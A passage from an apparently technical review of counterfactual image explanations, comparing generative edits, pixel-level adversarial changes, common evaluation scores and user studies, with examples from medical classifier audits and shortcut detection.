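and reports disease when f is above zero. A healthy X-ray from another scanner scores −2. A pixel search would add about half of the artefact, which nobody would see. If a generator can't draw the artefact, a search over its codes can only add a lesion, about twice as visible as a typical one. The classifier then reports disease, the image looks real, and a doctor finds it sensible.

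But a doctor who relied on this picture would be wrong about other patients. A typical lesion X-rayed on another scanner scores −1, so the classifier misses it. A healthy patient X-rayed on the first scanner scores 2, so the classifier wrongly reports a lesion. The picture is a true counterfactual, but it doesn't show that both errors come from the classifier's reliance on the scanner.

A realistic edit could also mislead a doctor about which feature the classifier uses. If the classifier relied on an artefact in X-rays and ignored lesions, a generator that had learned to draw lesions and the artefact together would add both. The artefact would change the diagnosis, but the doctor would think the lesion had.

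In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that generative methods explain one black box with another. They also argue that an audit doesn't need realistic edits. If a change that looks nothing like disease makes a classifier predict disease, the auditor should see it.

Kelly and colleagues' method uses no generator. To explain a "healthy" label, it finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels diseased, and looks up a minimal set of that scan's pixels that keeps the diseased label when the rest are set to a constant value. It then moves the pixel values in a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards values from that set, and tries a larger rectangle if the label doesn't change. On brain scans and photographs of skin lesions, they report that it changed labels with smaller edits than generative methods needed.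 But adversarial examples are also close to their originals, and the method takes only pixel values from the diseased scan, not their arrangement. A changed label therefore doesn't show whether the patch contains a feature the classifier uses to identify tumours or merely disturbs the classifier.

### What the usual scores measure

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses most of the field's standard scores. Flip rate measures how often the edit changes the classifier's prediction, FID measures realism, and LPIPS measures visible difference from the original. Identity measures use another network to check whether the original and edited images are still similar, or still show the same person.

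Copying most of the original pixels improves FID, so Qiao and colleagues add sFID, which compares edited versions of half the photographs with the originals of the other half. This removes the advantage of copying, but a speckled photograph would still score about as well as a real one.

COUT measures how concentrated the effective changes are. It copies the changed pixels into the original image a few at a time, largest changes first. Its value is the classifier's average probability for the target class over these steps, minus the average for the original class, so it lies between −1 and 1.

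The table shows what one would expect these scores to give two bad explanations.

| Score | Adversarial example | Attractive but unfaithful edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | close to 100% | high if the edit, or something hidden in it, changes the label |
| FID and sFID | very good | good |
| LPIPS and identity | nearly perfect | good if the edit is small |
| COUT | poor or good, depending on strength | good if a few pixels change the label |

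A strong enough attack can pass COUT, even though COUT looks like the measure most likely to catch speckle, which spreads over the whole image. In the linear classifier with 150,528 inputs, speckle of two brightness steps raises the score by 2.4, enough to change the label of a photograph that scores 2 below the boundary. If the score rises steadily as edited pixels replace the originals, the label changes only near the end, and COUT is about −0.34. Speckle of eight steps raises the score by 9.7, so the label changes much earlier and COUT is about 0.56. That would be higher than the 0.24 that Qiao and colleagues measured for ACE on portraits.

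Of the metrics Qiao and colleagues report, only the flip rate and COUT involve the classifier, and neither identifies the feature that changed its decision. Bender and colleagues' transfer test and retraining gain come closer to identifying it, but Qiao and colleagues don't report them.

### Working in the classifier's own features

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, argue that searching the codes of a separate generator neglects the classifier's own features and boundaries. Their method, Mirror-CFE, starts from the classifier's last layer of features, z, where the boundary between two classes is flat. If w is the difference between the two classes' weights and b the difference between their constants, the method moves the features to

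z − 2k · (w·z + b) / ‖w‖² · w

At k = 0.5 the features are on the decision boundary. At k = 1 they are the mirror image of the original features across it, and the two classes have swapped probabilities. (The printed formula divides by ‖w‖ only once, which gives a reflection only if ‖w‖ is 1.) The move to the boundary is the same step DeepFool takes, but in features instead of pixels.

Many images can produce the same features, and a decoder has to output one of them. Chowdhury and colleagues train their decoder much like a GAN, and reward it when the classifier's output for the decoded image matches the intended output. On average the two outputs differ by less than 3 percentage points, but a noisy image could match just as well. When they penalised distance from the original image, the decoder learned to add imperceptible noise. They replaced this penalty with a rule that ties relative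 distances between images to relative distances between their features.

The rule didn't fully solve the problem. Chowdhury and colleagues describe some of their first counterfactuals, those just past the boundary, as adversarial. These include the blood cell they show and two of the three items of clothing. Moving on to k = 1 made the changes visible.

One test for adversarial changes is to blur each counterfactual and check whether the classifier still assigns the target label. The first counterfactuals passed 99 per cent of the time, even on the datasets where they looked adversarial. A plain pixel attack passed 74 per cent of the time on digits and 99 per cent on blood cells, so passing is weak evidence that a change is meaningful.

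The other scores can mislead too. On digits, two older methods, REVISE and CEM, scored best for closeness and realism. Chowdhury and colleagues suspect the resulting images are adversarial examples, but the classifier gave only 2 to 3 per cent of them the target label, so most weren't counterfactuals of any kind. A comparison that left out this percentage, the flip rate, would have ranked the two methods first.

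### Leaving out features that shouldn't matter

Qiao and colleagues' method, CECAS, restricts which features an explanation may change. Like ACE, it runs an attack through a diffusion model. It also uses an autoencoder to split the classifier's internal features into causal factors, which determine the correct label, and spurious ones, which merely accompany it. An auxiliary classifier predicts the label from the spurious factors alone, and the search penalizes edits that change that prediction.

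On large portraits, CECAS changed the smile classifier's decision 97.9 per cent of the time, compared with 77.5 per cent for ACE, and its FID was better. Qiao and colleagues accept that the classifier may rely on spurious factors, but say that changing them often gives no meaningful or actionable explanation. When they increased the penalty on changing these factors, the share of edits that changed the classifier's decision fell steadily. They conclude that spurious factors had caused many of the earlier changes in decision. An auditor would want to see those factors, but the penalty keeps them out of the edited images.

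For example, ACE sometimes darkened women's chins to make them look old. Qiao and colleagues call this an artefact of the correlation between beards and age in men, and CECAS avoids it. ACE's picture is the more faithful explanation if the classifier treats a dark chin as a sign of age, but CECAS's is more faithful if the diffusion model added the dark patch regardless of the classifier. Darkening chins in real photographs and running the classifier on them would help to show which is the case.

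The split between causal and spurious factors may also fail where it matters most, because it assumes that the two are independent. In the X-ray example, the artefact and the lesion usually occur together and both predict the label, so the autoencoder could easily encode the artefact as a causal factor.

Qiao and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text, rate the counterfactuals, and it rated those from CECAS best on seven of eight tasks. They instructed it to judge, among other things, whether the edited regions were causally relevant. Edits that look medically or visually sensible score higher in this kind of rating, so an edit to the lesion would score above an edit to the artefact whichever one the classifier used.

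### What people learn from the pictures

Few experiments test whether people learn anything true about a classifier from visual counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) found only a handful of papers with user tests on images. One of the most careful is by Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*

Researchers invented two animals made of blocks, which differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. In the training images, colour and block shape were also correlated with the animal, and the classifier learned to use both. The classifier was an invertible network that ended in a linear score w·z + b. To make a counterfactual, the researchers added a multiple of w to the features z and ran the network backwards, so the result didn't depend on what a separate generator had learned.

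The study recruited 240 people, of whom 192 remained after exclusions. One group saw counterfactuals, and another saw 50 ordinary images sorted by the classifier's score. Everyone judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Attribute | Counterfactuals | Sorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 100.0 | 85.9 |
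| Colour (relevant) | 82.3 | 59.2 |
| Block shape (relevant) | 90.3 | 93.0 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 79.0 | 95.8 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| All five | 84.5 | 80.8 |

The overall difference was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals did help people find the colour bias, which was the harder one to see in sorted images. (A third group saw automatically discovered concepts and got only 32 per cent right, worse than guessing.)

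The errors about the background came partly from a faint change in its colour. This change averaged 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.662 for the legs. Twenty-one people mentioned noticing a change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. In a separate test, altering the background flipped the classifier's answer for 2.6 per cent of images, but in no consistent direction. An explanation derived directly from the classifier can therefore still mislead people if it includes changes that hardly matter.

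An image can look real and make medical sense without showing what the classifier uses. The user study in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* found that ophthalmologists could hardly tell counterfactual images of the retina from real ones, and that the images contained clinically meaningful information. The lesion in the X-ray example could also look real and be clinically meaningful.

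### Audits of medical classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions, including two from smartphone apps, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (journal version: *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, 2023). They used progressive exaggeration and took two precautions against changes that come from the generator.

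In the original method, the discriminator compares an edited image with real images that get a similar output from the classifier. This can push the generator to copy anything those images have in common, relevant or not. DeGrave and colleagues instead had the discriminator compare edited images with real images of every kind, regardless of the classifier's output. They also made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each photograph and compared the two, so that any flaw common to both would cancel out.

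Two dermatologists examined thousands of these pairs without knowing which classifier or label they came from. The most common difference was a darker lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. The classifiers also responded to hair, to brown spots on the surrounding skin, and to how pink the whole image was. For one classifier, 42 per cent of pairs differed in pinkness.

DeGrave and colleagues checked this last finding without a generator, by shifting the colours of 20,260 real photographs. A pinker tint made one classifier's predictions more benign and another's more malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. This is strong evidence for the role of colour. They couldn't check most of the other attributes this way, because no existing tool could reliably change a lesion's pigment pattern and nothing else.

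The audit could still miss a faint artefact, because the dermatologists could record only what they noticed and could describe. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that a subtle change might have a large effect on a prediction. The generator could also change separate attributes together. "Malignant" versions often had darker surrounding skin, but the pictures don't show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to lighting.

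*RoentMod* (2025) describes tools that edit medical images from written instructions. An auditor using such a tool has to think of a shortcut before testing for it.

### Finding shortcuts and removing them

An experimenter who plants a shortcut knows what the explanation should reveal. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* uses training images in which a misleading cue, such as background brightness, matches the correct label 98 per cent of the time. A teacher, which can be a person or a program, marks a counterfactual as false if it changes the classifier's label but not the feature that should determine that label. CECAS tries to avoid these false counterfactuals, but here the classifier trains on them with their original labels, and so learns to ignore the cue.

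On the images of squares, only 17.5 per cent of the method's attempts changed the label and passed the transfer test, but retraining removed 82.6 per cent of the classifier's errors. For blond hair, SCE passed the same test in 92 per cent of attempts and the newer method in 42 per cent, but retraining produced similar gains of 23.4 and 20.4 per cent. A modest number of informative pictures can therefore be enough to repair a classifier. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reports that this kind of retraining beat other corrections on five datasets and did not require anyone to name the shortcut in advance.

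In October 2026, Bender and colleagues reported a shortcut that nobody had planted. Their classifier used features from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model, to tell freight cars from passenger cars. They ranked the 6,144 visual features in a public dictionary by how often editing each one changed the classifier's decision. The ranking included graffiti, a known shortcut for freight cars, and railway tracks, a new one. The pictures showed that the "tracks" feature represented a central view down a receding track, which its automatic name didn't convey.

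Retraining against this shortcut raised accuracy from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent, averaged over cars of both kinds with and without such tracks. That removed about a fifth of the errors, which suggests that the classifier had used the tracks. But the dictionary came from CLIP, a different model, and the method can't find a feature that the dictionary lacks.

### Explanations limited to what people can see

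Supporters of realistic edits can reply that an explanation for people has to leave out signals people can't see. A doctor can't use a pattern of speckle the way they can use a lesion, which they can discuss with a colleague. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* sets a general requirement that changes not be too subtle. Sixt and colleagues' results support this requirement, since even a barely visible change of background misled some people.

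The reply is reasonable, but it means accepting that the picture shows only part of what the classifier uses. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that invisible patterns help to predict labels, the missing part may be large, and the picture doesn't show how large. The omission does little harm while the invisible and visible signals occur together, but becomes dangerous when they stop occurring together, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner.

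An engineer who suspects that the artefact affects the classifier can test this by editing real X-rays. A patient with a typical lesion, X-rayed on the first scanner, scores 3. Removing the lesion from the image lowers the score to 2, and the classifier still reports disease. Removing the artefact instead lowers the score to −1 and reverses the diagnosis. The realistic counterfactual would give the engineer no reason to try removing the artefact. The pixel search might, if the engineer subtracted the original image from the edited one and recognised the scanner's pattern in the difference.
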